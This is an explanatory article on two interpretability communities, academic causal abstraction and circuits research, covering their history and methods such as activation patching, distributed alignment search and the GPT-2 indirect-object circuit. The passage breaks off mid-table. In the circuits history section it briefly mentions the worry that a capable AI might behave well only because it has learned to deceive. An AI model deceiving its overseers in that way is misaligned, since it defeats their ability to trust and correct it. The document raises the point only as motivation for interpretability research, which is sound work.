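# Causal abstraction and circuits research: two approaches to rigour in interpreting neural networks

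## Which two research communities are being compared, and how did they form?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Some of its methods only compare inputs with outputs, while others study the numbers the network computes in between. Much of the second kind of work on language models has come from two communities. Academic NLP interpretability developed within natural language processing (NLP), the university field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. Its members publish at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and at the BlackboxNLP workshop. The circuits community began with Circuits, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from 2020, and grew at AI companies, on internet forums about AI risk and in mentoring programmes. Both communities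 study the same kinds of model with many of the same tools, but they disagree about how a researcher should get from first observations of a network to an explanation that deserves belief.

### Activations, layers and attention heads

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, a network design from 2017. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is a convenient example. According to Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), an online reference by a leading circuits researcher, the model turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer computes an update for every position in the text and adds it to the vector already there, so the vector at a position is a running sum of everything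 the network has computed there so far.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, which vary with the input. Its weights are the numbers it learned during training. They stay the same for every input and determine how each activation is computed from earlier ones.

A layer in GPT-2 Small has two parts. One is a block of 3,072 neurons that works on each position separately. The other is a set of 12 attention heads, the only components that can move information from one position to another. For every position *i* a head computes a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. It then compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

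*a*(*i*,*j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

(The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor.) The head averages the value vectors using these weights, maps the average back to 768 numbers and adds the result at position *i*. Nanda illustrates this with the text "The Eiffel Tower is in". At the word "in", a head could put nearly all its weight on the position of "Tower", where earlier layers have stored something about Paris, and copy that information forward to the position of "in".

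### Why finding a concept does not show that the network uses it

Methods for studying activations come in two sorts, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, label observation and intervention.

The classic tool for observation is the probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer records that a sentence's subject is plural. The researcher runs the network on many sentences with singular and plural subjects, saves the layer's activation *h* for each, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. Often the classifier is linear, which means it computes *w* · *h* + *b* and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero. If it does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activation contains the information, and *w* gives a direction for reading it.

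An activation can contain information that the network doesn't use. For example, an activation might have only two components, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that both track whether the subject is plural, while later layers use only *h*₁. A probe trained on *h*₂ would score perfectly, even though *h*₂ has no effect on the network's output. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of components, which can encode many facts about a sentence that no later layer uses.

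To find out which traces matter, a researcher has to intervene by running the network up to an activation, changing that activation, and letting the rest of the computation proceed from the new value. In the example, setting *h*₂ to zero doesn't change the output, but setting *h*₁ to zero does. Instead of zero, the researcher can use the activation that the network had on a different input, a technique now called activation patching. Both communities came to rely on it, by separate routes.

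### Academic NLP interpretability, 2016 to 2020

The analysis of neural networks for language has roots older than the deep learning revival, according to Belinkov and Glass's *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), but its continuous history starts about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts that NLP researchers began publishing focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural models that year, at first mostly in recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Older NLP systems had relied on linguistic concepts that people built in by hand, and neural networks had largely done away with them. Belinkov and Glass write that much of the early analysis examined how the networks captured those concepts.

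Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, alongside a major NLP conference. They report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) that it received 75 submissions and that more than 600 conference attendees signed up. Contributors borrowed from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as well as from machine learning. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

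During this period, researchers trained probes on every layer they could and found, among other things, that lower layers tend to encode local features of the text. Critics then ran control experiments. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, without careful experimental design many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, so a probe's success could not count as evidence of what the network had learned in training. Researchers also disagreed about attention weights, which some had been reading as explanations of a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation*, published in 2019, drew a reply that same year, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which Wiegreffe co-wrote.

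Some researchers responded to such problems by intervening more on the networks they studied. Many studies of single neurons already used interventions to check their findings, but few were designed around them from the start. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the first uses of activation patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues on gender bias and one, published at BlackboxNLP, by Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts on logical inference in language. Geiger and Potts went on to develop causal abstraction, the school in which researchers write a hypothesis as a small causal model before testing it on the network.

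### The circuits community, 2020 to 2023

Meanwhile, most machine learning research focused on images. In computer vision, interpretability largely meant saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a network's decision, typically by computing how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. By the late 2010s, a series of critical papers had made many people distrust these maps. Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, later recalled a senior colleague who was so put off by them that they dismissed interpretability altogether. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to get such sceptics to take a second look.

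The name first appeared in public in the Circuits articles, which Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. They studied image classifiers and tried to work out from the weights why individual neurons behave as they do. One of their best-known examples is a group of neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation. In the usage that grew out of this work, a circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour.

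Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they began a second series, on transformers. Their stated goal was to reverse engineer the network's computations, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The first big result on language models followed in March 2022 with a report on induction heads, which explain how a model given the sequence A B A B A predicts B. An earlier attention head records, at each position, which token came just before. At the final A, a later head attends to positions whose preceding token was A, which hold B, and raises the probability of B. Nanda, a former member of the Anthropic team, said on the podcast AXRP in early 2023 that the team had found the circuit in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion weights.

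The academic community specialised in language, but hardly anyone noticed the new arrivals. Many came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, and Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute their interest to arguments that language models pose an existential risk which deeper understanding might reduce. Nanda gave a similar reason on AXRP, saying that it may be hard to tell whether a system as capable as a person is behaving well because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive. Nanda also said that the work was fun, and that this mattered quite a lot. From 2021 the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors in AI alignment, became a main way into the field, and charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants.

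Until mid-2023, most results appeared in blog posts or on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and members of the community discussed them on Discord and Slack. Some members opposed publication on principle, because anything that explains networks might also help companies build dangerous ones sooner. On the AXRP podcast, Nanda called this by far the most likely way for the work to do net harm, and mentioned that induction heads may have inspired a paper proposing an alternative to the transformer. Informal publishing made the field hard to enter through the academic literature. Bereska and Gavves wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) that its most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists.

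### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah used the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits work from saliency maps, but that contrast faded as the circuits community turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses in which people now use the term, two based on method and two on who does the research. The table applies each sense to a probing study of the older academic kind, which involves no intervention, and to the causal abstraction work of Geiger and colleagues.

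| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Older probing study | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work that comes out of the circuits community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, above all on language models | Yes | Yes |

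The third row is odd. Causal abstraction has about as strong a claim to the word "mechanism" as any work in the field, but it does not qualify in the narrow cultural sense because of who does it. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly sort papers by social ties. They assign a paper to the circuits community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment movement, and to the academic community if its authors have close ties to ACL interpretability.

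Nanda, writing from the circuits side, had made a similar point. Nanda's 2022 glossary defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its weights, but relies little on that definition to distinguish the field from the rest of interpretability. Nanda writes that the field mostly feels distinct in its culture, its taste for certain results and directions, and the kinds of evidence its members care about. Nanda adds that circuits researchers more often study one model on one task in great detail, and warns readers to take the whole account with a pinch of salt. The glossary lists probing among techniques from outside the field. It also puts ROME, a 2022 method for editing a model's stored facts, in that category, even though the ROME paper used activation patching, which the glossary recommends as a core technique.

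Standards of evidence do differ in places. Some academic researchers, including Geiger, want to reserve "mechanistic" for explanations that trace the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the explanation of induction heads falls short of that standard because it does not cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. Nanda, by contrast, lists induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit.

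### The dispute over credit in 2023

In 2023, researchers began presenting papers as mechanistic interpretability at an academic machine learning conference, to the mild irritation of academic NLP researchers. Most of the argument took place on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed one paper on reading and controlling models through their internal representations, but complained that it failed to engage with about five years of work on the subject. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was once again the time of year for reinventing probing. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that another post repeated many claims already in print, with little acknowledgement of the earlier work.

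The posts are short, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected them, are not neutral. They published their history at BlackboxNLP, though they discussed it with Olah and Nanda first. The complaint about missing citations is strongest where dates can be checked. Nanda's glossary traced activation patching to the 2022 ROME paper, but Vig's group and Geiger's had used it two years earlier, and Belinkov co-authored both the ROME paper and Vig's. Popular circuits guides often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would not have come across the debate over probing. The broader suggestion that circuits researchers had only rediscovered earlier findings is harder to support. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the induction heads report went beyond earlier studies of individual attention heads by explaining how two heads work together.

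The neglect was mutual. Many academic researchers did not know the circuits community existed, because it did not publish in the venues they read. Michael Saxon, one of the complainants, partly blamed policies that made it harder for junior researchers to share and publicise manuscripts early, and the ACL's preprint rules did discourage circuits researchers from submitting. Belinkov publicly asked them to submit to NLP venues anyway, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide that December. There, Nanda conceded that circuits researchers had pursued general machine learning conferences and neglected specialised NLP ones.

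Saphra and Wiegreffe find that both communities shared curiosity and a sense of social responsibility, but they associate the worry about catastrophe mainly with the circuits side. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who retell this history largely from Saphra and Wiegreffe, go beyond what their source supports when they write that AI safety was the common goal of both communities.

The two names describe tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly under either. Causal abstraction is one school within academic NLP interpretability, where other researchers train probes, borrow from linguistics or study what kinds of formal language a network can recognise. On the circuits side, the research group Redwood Research had devised causal scrubbing by the end of 2022. This algorithm tests whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behaviour, and Nanda noted that its documentation ran to about a hundred pages.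 In October 2023, in the middle of the quarrel, Geiger and Nanda co-authored a paper on how language models represent sentiment.

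## How does causal abstraction test a claim about what a network computes?

Causal abstraction treats a neural network and a proposed explanation of it as two causal models of one process, the first very detailed and the second simple enough for a person to follow. The explanation counts as correct if the two models respond in the same way when a researcher intervenes on them. Researchers have also used this idea to analyse weather patterns, human brains and epidemics, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction*, an article in the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) that sets out the general theory. Researchers can't measure every cell of a brain or reset it at will, but they can read and overwrite every activation in an artificial network exactly, so the detailed causal facts about the network are all available. The hard part is finding a simple description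 that is also true of the network.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) divided the analysis into three stages. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, searches for the parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and then intervenes on both the model and the network to see whether the results agree. They illustrate this with a network that takes three whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum.

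### Writing down the hypothesis

A causal model consists of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and letting the rest of the model run as before.

A person might add three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. As a high-level model *H*, that procedure has one intermediate variable, *S*, and an output, *O*:

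*S* = *x* + *y*

*O* = *S* + *z*

Given the input (1,2,3), *S* is 3 and *O* is 6. If a researcher sets *S* to 9 and keeps the inputs the same, *O* becomes 12.

Other procedures produce the same sums. A network could add *y* and *z* first, or add all three numbers in one step. These procedures give the same answers on all 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the network's answers can't distinguish them. But they imply different results when someone changes a value partway through the computation.

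To test *H*, the researcher also needs an alignment map, which specifies where in the network each variable of *H* is supposed to be and how to translate activations into values of that variable. Suppose the map pairs *S* with *A*, the activation vector at one particular layer and position. The researcher already knows how to translate the network's inputs and output, and the JMLR paper derives the translation for *S* from the network's own runs. The value of *A* when the network processes (4,5,6) translates to 9, and so does its value for (3,6,0). If *A* had the same value for two inputs whose first two numbers have different sums, no consistent translation would exist and *H* would fail at that location.

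Geiger and colleagues prove in the JMLR paper that every alignment map of this kind combines three operations. It drops the parts of the network that match nothing in *H*, merges groups of neurons into single variables, and merges values that count as the same in *H*, such as the vectors for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. A network in which everything connects to everything can therefore have a high-level model with only a few arrows.

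### Swapping activations between inputs

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (4,5,6), and saves the vector at *A*. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1,2,3), replaces the vector at *A* with the saved one, and runs the later layers. This much is activation patching, and an interchange intervention also makes the matching change in *H*, setting *S* to its value on the source input, 9, and leaving *z* at its base value, 3. *H* then outputs 12, and the network passes if it also outputs 12.

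Rival hypotheses about *A* predict different outputs. If *A* stores only *x*, the patched network outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. But a single swap can fail to distinguish some rivals from each other. Each number in (4,5,6) is three larger than its counterpart in (1,2,3), so an activation that stored only *y* or only *z* would also produce a 9. With the source input (5,9,4), each hypothesis predicts a different output.

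| What later layers take from *A* | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (5,9,4) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 17 |
| *x* only | 9 | 10 |
| *y* only | 9 | 13 |
| *z* only | 9 | 7 |
| The finished sum | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the case where probing is misleading, because a probe might still recover *x* + *y* from *A* even though later layers ignore it.

*A* may also contain information that *H* leaves out, such as a trace of *z*. This is consistent with the hypothesis as long as later layers don't use the trace. If they did, the source's 6 would affect the output, and it would not be 12.

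### The consistency condition and its graded version

The swap is one instance of a general requirement. Let *i* be an intervention on the network *N* that sets its input and perhaps some of its activations. Let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on *H*, and let τ translate the resulting state of the network into values of *H*'s variables. *H* is an abstraction of *N* if, for every intervention that the alignment map covers,

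τ(*N* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, applies it to *H* and runs *H*. The two results must match. In the example, patching *A* and reading the network's answer must give 12, the same result as setting *S* to 9 in *H*.

The condition applies only to interventions that have a translation. Interchange interventions use vectors that the network produces on actual inputs, so each vector corresponds to one value of *S*. If a researcher overwrote *A* with arbitrary numbers, *H* would have no corresponding value, and the output would not test the hypothesis.

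The adding network has 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. If every swap came out as predicted, the researcher could conclude that *A* plays the role of *S*. Networks that people train on realistic tasks rarely agree with a simple model every time, so researchers report the share of swaps that succeed. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Write *N*(*b*,*s*) for the network's output on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and *H*(*b*,*s*) for the high-level model's output after the matching change. With *n* inputs,

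IIA = (1/*n*²) Σ_b Σ_s **1**[*N*(*b*,*s*) = *H*(*b*,*s*)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if they are not. A hypothesis with several intermediate variables can use a separate source for each, and the sum then runs over all of them. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the comparison measures only ordinary accuracy.

Even false hypotheses score above zero. If the researcher believes that *A* stores *x* + *y* when it stores only *x*, the two outputs still agree whenever base and source have the same *y*, which gives an IIA of 10%. If the network ignores *A* altogether, they agree whenever the two inputs have the same *x* + *y*, in about 6.7% of pairs. With a yes-or-no variable, many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a worthless hypothesis can reach 50% or more. An IIA therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, and even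 a high IIA can fall short of the exact condition, which requires the outputs to agree on every swap.

### A first large test, on logical inference

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. An algorithm had generated and labelled the sentences, which contained many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. These steps gave the researchers hypotheses to test, since a network that had mastered the task might have learned the same ones.

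They trained two networks on 500,000 examples. BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on ordinary text, scored 88.5% on a deliberately hard test set. A bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 99.4% on its training data but only 46.3% on the test set.

For each phrase-level step in the algorithm, the researchers wrote a high-level model with a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases (e.g. "stale bread" and "bread"). They looked for a location in the network that played that variable's role, trying 11 of BERT's 12 layers and a limited set of word positions. At each location they ran a million swaps, covering all pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly.

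They linked two examples if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer. They then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other, rather than summarising the results with IIA. Within such a group, the high-level model describes the network without exception. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the answer, which ruled out locations with no influence. For nearly all the phrases, they found a substantial group in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at almost every location tested, but the swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few.

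Two features of the design limit what the result supports. The search selected each group because the hypothesis worked on it, so the result doesn't show whether the hypothesis would hold for a new sentence. The researchers had also trained both networks to label the relation between each pair of matching phrases, and without those extra examples BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. A network trained to compute phrase relations is more likely to contain them. The LSTM had the same training but showed little of the structure, so the contrast between the two networks is still some evidence.

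In response to BERT's partial success, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed using interchange interventions as a training signal, so that BERT would represent the phrase relations fully and therefore solve the task perfectly.

### Distributed alignment search

The early method looked for a variable in a whole activation vector or in a set of neurons that represented only that variable. But networks often spread a variable over neurons that also help represent something else, in which case no set of neurons isolates it.

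The adding network can show the problem. Suppose *A* consists of two neurons that mix *S* = *x* + *y* with *z*:

*h*₁ = 0.8*S* − 0.6*z*

*h*₂ = 0.6*S* + 0.8*z*

The later layers compute 0.2*h*₁ + 1.4*h*₂, which equals *S* + *z*. On the base input (1,2,3) the neurons hold (0.6, 4.2), and on the source input (4,5,6) they hold (3.6, 10.2). Swapping only the first neuron gives an output of 6.6, swapping only the second gives 14.4, and swapping both gives 15. None of these is the predicted 12, so a researcher who tried every set of neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not use *x* + *y*.

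The values can be read from the vector along different axes. After a rotation, its two coordinates are 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂, which equals *S*, and −0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂, which equals *z*. In these coordinates, the base vector is (3,3) and the source vector is (9,6). Replacing the base vector's first coordinate with the source's gives (9,3). Rotating back gives neuron values of (5.4, 7.8), from which the later layers compute 12.

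Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, turned this into a general procedure called distributed alignment search (DAS). Let *h*_b and *h*_s be the activation vectors on the base and source inputs. Let *R* be a rotation matrix, whose transpose *R*ᵀ undoes the rotation, and let *m* be a vector with a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for every coordinate to keep. DAS replaces the base vector with

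*h*\* = *R*ᵀ[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rh*_b + *m* ∘ *Rh*_s]

where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it by gradient descent. It begins with some rotation, performs swaps through it, and compares the network's outputs with those that *H* predicts. It then adjusts *R* to reduce the total mismatch:

minimise over *R*: Σ_b Σ_s Loss(*N*_R(*b*,*s*), *H*(*b*,*s*))

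Here *N*_R(*b*,*s*) is the network's output after a swap through *R*. The search changes only the alignment map, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Because the search trains on answers from *H*, it can find a misleading subspace if it is flexible enough. Researchers therefore need to test the rotation on inputs that were not used in training.

### Equality and entailment

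Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to small networks that take two pairs of objects and output whether the pairs stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The natural solution is to check whether each pair is equal and then compare the two results. With this as the high-level model, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60 there, where chance is about 0.50. A rival model, in which the network stores the first object until the last step, scored close to chance. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data that DAS trained on, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

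Their other test again used BERT, on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation. DAS found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer. They then learned a second rotation inside the part of the activation that seemed to hold the entailment relation. That part split almost perfectly into one piece for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so it held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

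The same thing can happen in the adding network. If *A* keeps *x* in one neuron and *y* in another, and a later layer adds them, replacing all of *A* with its values from (4,5,6) still produces 12. *H* passes every test, although the network has not yet added *x* and *y* at that point. Replacing only the neuron for *x* produces 9, which shows that *x* is stored separately. *H* is a correct simplification either way, but swapping the whole of *A* is not enough to show that *A* "stores *x* + *y*". In the equality networks, the second rotation found no separately stored parts (its IIA stayed around 0.51), which is good evidence that those networks represent equality itself.

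### Price comparison in Alpaca

All these networks were small or had been trained for the task they were tested on. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. The prices were always between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. With gaps in this range, it answered 85% of prompts correctly.

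DAS as first designed requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap, and trying every number would take thousands of separate searches over Alpaca's 4,096-dimensional vectors. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number instead. The entries of *m* start as fractions, and training gradually pushes each to 0 or 1. Successful searches used 5 to 10% of the coordinates for each variable.

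All four high-level models compared solve the task perfectly. The last column of the table gives the approximate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with a random rotation instead of a learned one.

| Intermediate variable or variables | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower price? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower price? Is it below the upper price? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
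| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two prices together, as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

One pair of prompts shows how swaps can distinguish these models. In the base prompt, the question is whether $3.50 lies between $1.30 and $8.55. In the source prompt, it is whether $1.00 lies between $2.00 and $7.00. If Alpaca stores the result of comparing the amount with the lower price, swapping in the source result should change the base answer from yes to no, because $1.00 is below $2.00. If Alpaca stores the midpoint or the interval instead, the swap puts a midpoint of $4.50 or a range of $2.00 to $7.00 into the base run. The answer should remain yes, because $3.50 still qualifies in either case.

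The two models that compare the amount with a price score clearly higher. The first is the second with one variable left out, so they are not really rivals. Their IIA could hardly have been much higher, because the high-level models always give the right answer and Alpaca doesn't, so some swaps will fail whatever the network computes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, IIA for the model with two comparisons was still 0.71, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca used the same mechanism there and narrowly missed the right answer.

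The tests on new prompts are stronger evidence than the scores in the table, which are the best found across many layers and positions. The researchers learned a rotation on prompts with the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to prompts with the range $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. Alignments also still worked when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases. In a randomly initialised network, the search found alignments that scored up to 0.69, but these scores dropped to zero on the same checks.

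Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca solves the task by implementing an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables. The experiments support a somewhat narrower claim, that Alpaca computes something equivalent to those comparisons and relies on it for its answer. They don't explain how Alpaca compares $3.50 with $1.30, because the high-level model treats the comparison as a single step. The researchers point out that they could test only the models they thought of, and that failing to find a structure does not show it is absent. They add that even an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

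### One theory for many methods

Geiger and colleagues argue in the JMLR paper that most of the field's other methods also test causal abstraction, but with simpler high-level models than the ones above. For example, a researcher who ablates an attention head by setting its output to zero, and sees the network's grammar deteriorate, has in effect tested a high-level model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the head is working. In circuit analysis, the researcher cuts every connection outside the proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour survives, so the switch records whether the rest of the network is disconnected.

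A sparse autoencoder (SAE), used at an earlier stage, is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In the theory, this counts as a change of coordinates, like the rotation in DAS, but no high-level model guides the learning, so a researcher still has to work out afterwards which variable, if any, each feature corresponds to. Unlike a rotation, which loses no information, an SAE never reconstructs the original activations perfectly, so the change of coordinates is only approximate.

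| Method | High-level model | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patching to find a mediator | Input → activation → output | The input affects the output through this activation |
| Ablation | Input, on/off switch, output | The network needs this component for the behaviour |
| Circuit analysis | Input, switch for everything outside the circuit, output | The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour |
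| SAE | None until someone matches features to variables | The features approximately rewrite the activation |
| DAS | Whatever model the researcher writes | Certain directions play the role of a given variable |

The theory mainly helps researchers by showing how much they can conclude from each experiment. Removing *A* from the adding network would spoil the answer whether *A* stored *x*, *x* + *y* or the finished sum. The ablation therefore shows that the network uses *A*, but researchers need swaps to find out what it uses *A* for. Likewise, isolating a circuit does not show what its parts compute, because the three-variable model has no variables for them.

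The theory also makes explicit the choices behind any faithfulness score, which measures how closely an explanation matches what the network does. The researcher has to decide how to compare two outputs, which interventions to sample and how to combine the results. If the adding network always output 11 where *H* predicted 12, IIA would be zero, but the average error would be only 1. A good average can also hide bad failures on a few inputs, which the worst case would show. Geiger and colleagues don't recommend a single combination. They expect the right one to depend on the use, with a perfect match needed for some safety-related inputs.

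Causal abstraction doesn't help a researcher think of a hypothesis, decide how high a score is high enough, or choose which units to study. Many researchers assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which a rotation can find. Whether that assumption holds is a question for experiments, and the theory also permits non-linear alignment maps. However, a more permissive map makes a good score easier to obtain.

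The unification is also partly redescription. In the three-variable model of an ablation, the output rule copies the network's own answers while the switch is off, so half of the model is true by construction. A method can therefore be a case of causal abstraction without providing the kind of evidence that the swaps in Alpaca did. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they discuss steering, in which researchers push activations in a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour. Steering can force a network into states that no input would produce, so it may show how to control the network without revealing anything about how it normally computes its answers.

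Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that the field has not agreed on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They restate the theory in category theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how processes combine. Their version covers most of the existing definitions with one consistency equation. It also formally defines abstraction for the rotated swaps that DAS performs, which they say earlier work had used without such a definition. The usual condition for abstraction compares the two models' results after an intervention, but they propose a stricter one that requires each mechanism of the high-level model, such as the rule *S* = *x* + *y*, to match an identifiable piece of the network. They leave open how often real examples meet it.

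## How do circuits researchers find and check an explanation?

Circuits researchers use largely the same interventions as researchers in causal abstraction, who write the high-level model before testing the network. A circuits researcher usually starts with a behaviour, finds the parts of the network that affect it, and then writes the high-level model as an ordinary prose description of what those parts do. Some studies give only a diagram and never state an algorithm.

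Nanda (2024), in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, treats "activation patching" and "interchange interventions" as two names for one technique. Both make the same change to the network, but an interchange intervention is paired with a matching change in a high-level model, which most circuits studies don't have.

The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a Redwood Research study that explained how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary", the indirect object, as the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers chose this task partly because a simple rule solves it: pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. They therefore began with a rough idea of the algorithm, but without a model that assigned its steps to parts of the network.

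### Measuring what affects the answer

Researchers first choose a number to measure the behaviour. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Wang and colleagues used the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as recognising that a name comes next, cancels out. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name outscored the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences.

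A quick way to see which components matter is direct logit attribution. Because the network computes the logits from the running sum of all its components' outputs, a researcher can split the logit difference into one term per component:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (1/σ) Σ_c *o*_c · (*u*_Mary − *u*_John)

Here *o*_c is the vector that component *c* adds at the last position, *u* is the vector the network uses to score a token, and σ is a scaling factor. The formula leaves out constant terms. This method takes a single run and no intervention. But as Nanda warns, it works best near the final layer, because it misses any component that affects the answer only through later components.

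Patching detects those indirect effects if the two prompts differ only in the respect under study. Nanda's example is a pair of prompts, one asking which sport Michael Jordan plays and the other asking the same about Babe Ruth. Deleting a component from the Jordan run might remove the fact about basketball, but it might also remove the information that the text is about sport or is in English. The Ruth prompt is also about sport and in English, so replacing the component's activation with the one from the Ruth run keeps that information and changes the athlete.

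Wang and colleagues made their source inputs by keeping each sentence's template and replacing the names with three unrelated ones. The grammar stayed the same, but no name appeared twice, so there was no right answer.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

An ordinary patch to an attention head affects everything after it, so researchers can't tell which route the effect took. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the routes. They replaced a head's output with its value from the source input, but only along the direct path to a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or the query of a later head, so that no other attention head could carry the change there. They then recomputed everything after the receiver. If the logit difference changed, the head influenced that receiver directly.

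The researchers began at the logits. Of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, only a few in the last layers had a large direct effect on them. For three of these heads, patching the path to the logits sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". The researchers then checked where these heads attend and found that, on average, 59% of their attention was on "Mary", which suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to.

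To test that, the researchers fed the vector for a name through the weight matrices that determine what a head writes, as if the head were attending only to that name. They then checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three "name mover heads".

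Wang and colleagues next investigated why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four more heads. They then studied those heads and continued towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of heads | Attention (from → to) | Role | Path patching that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
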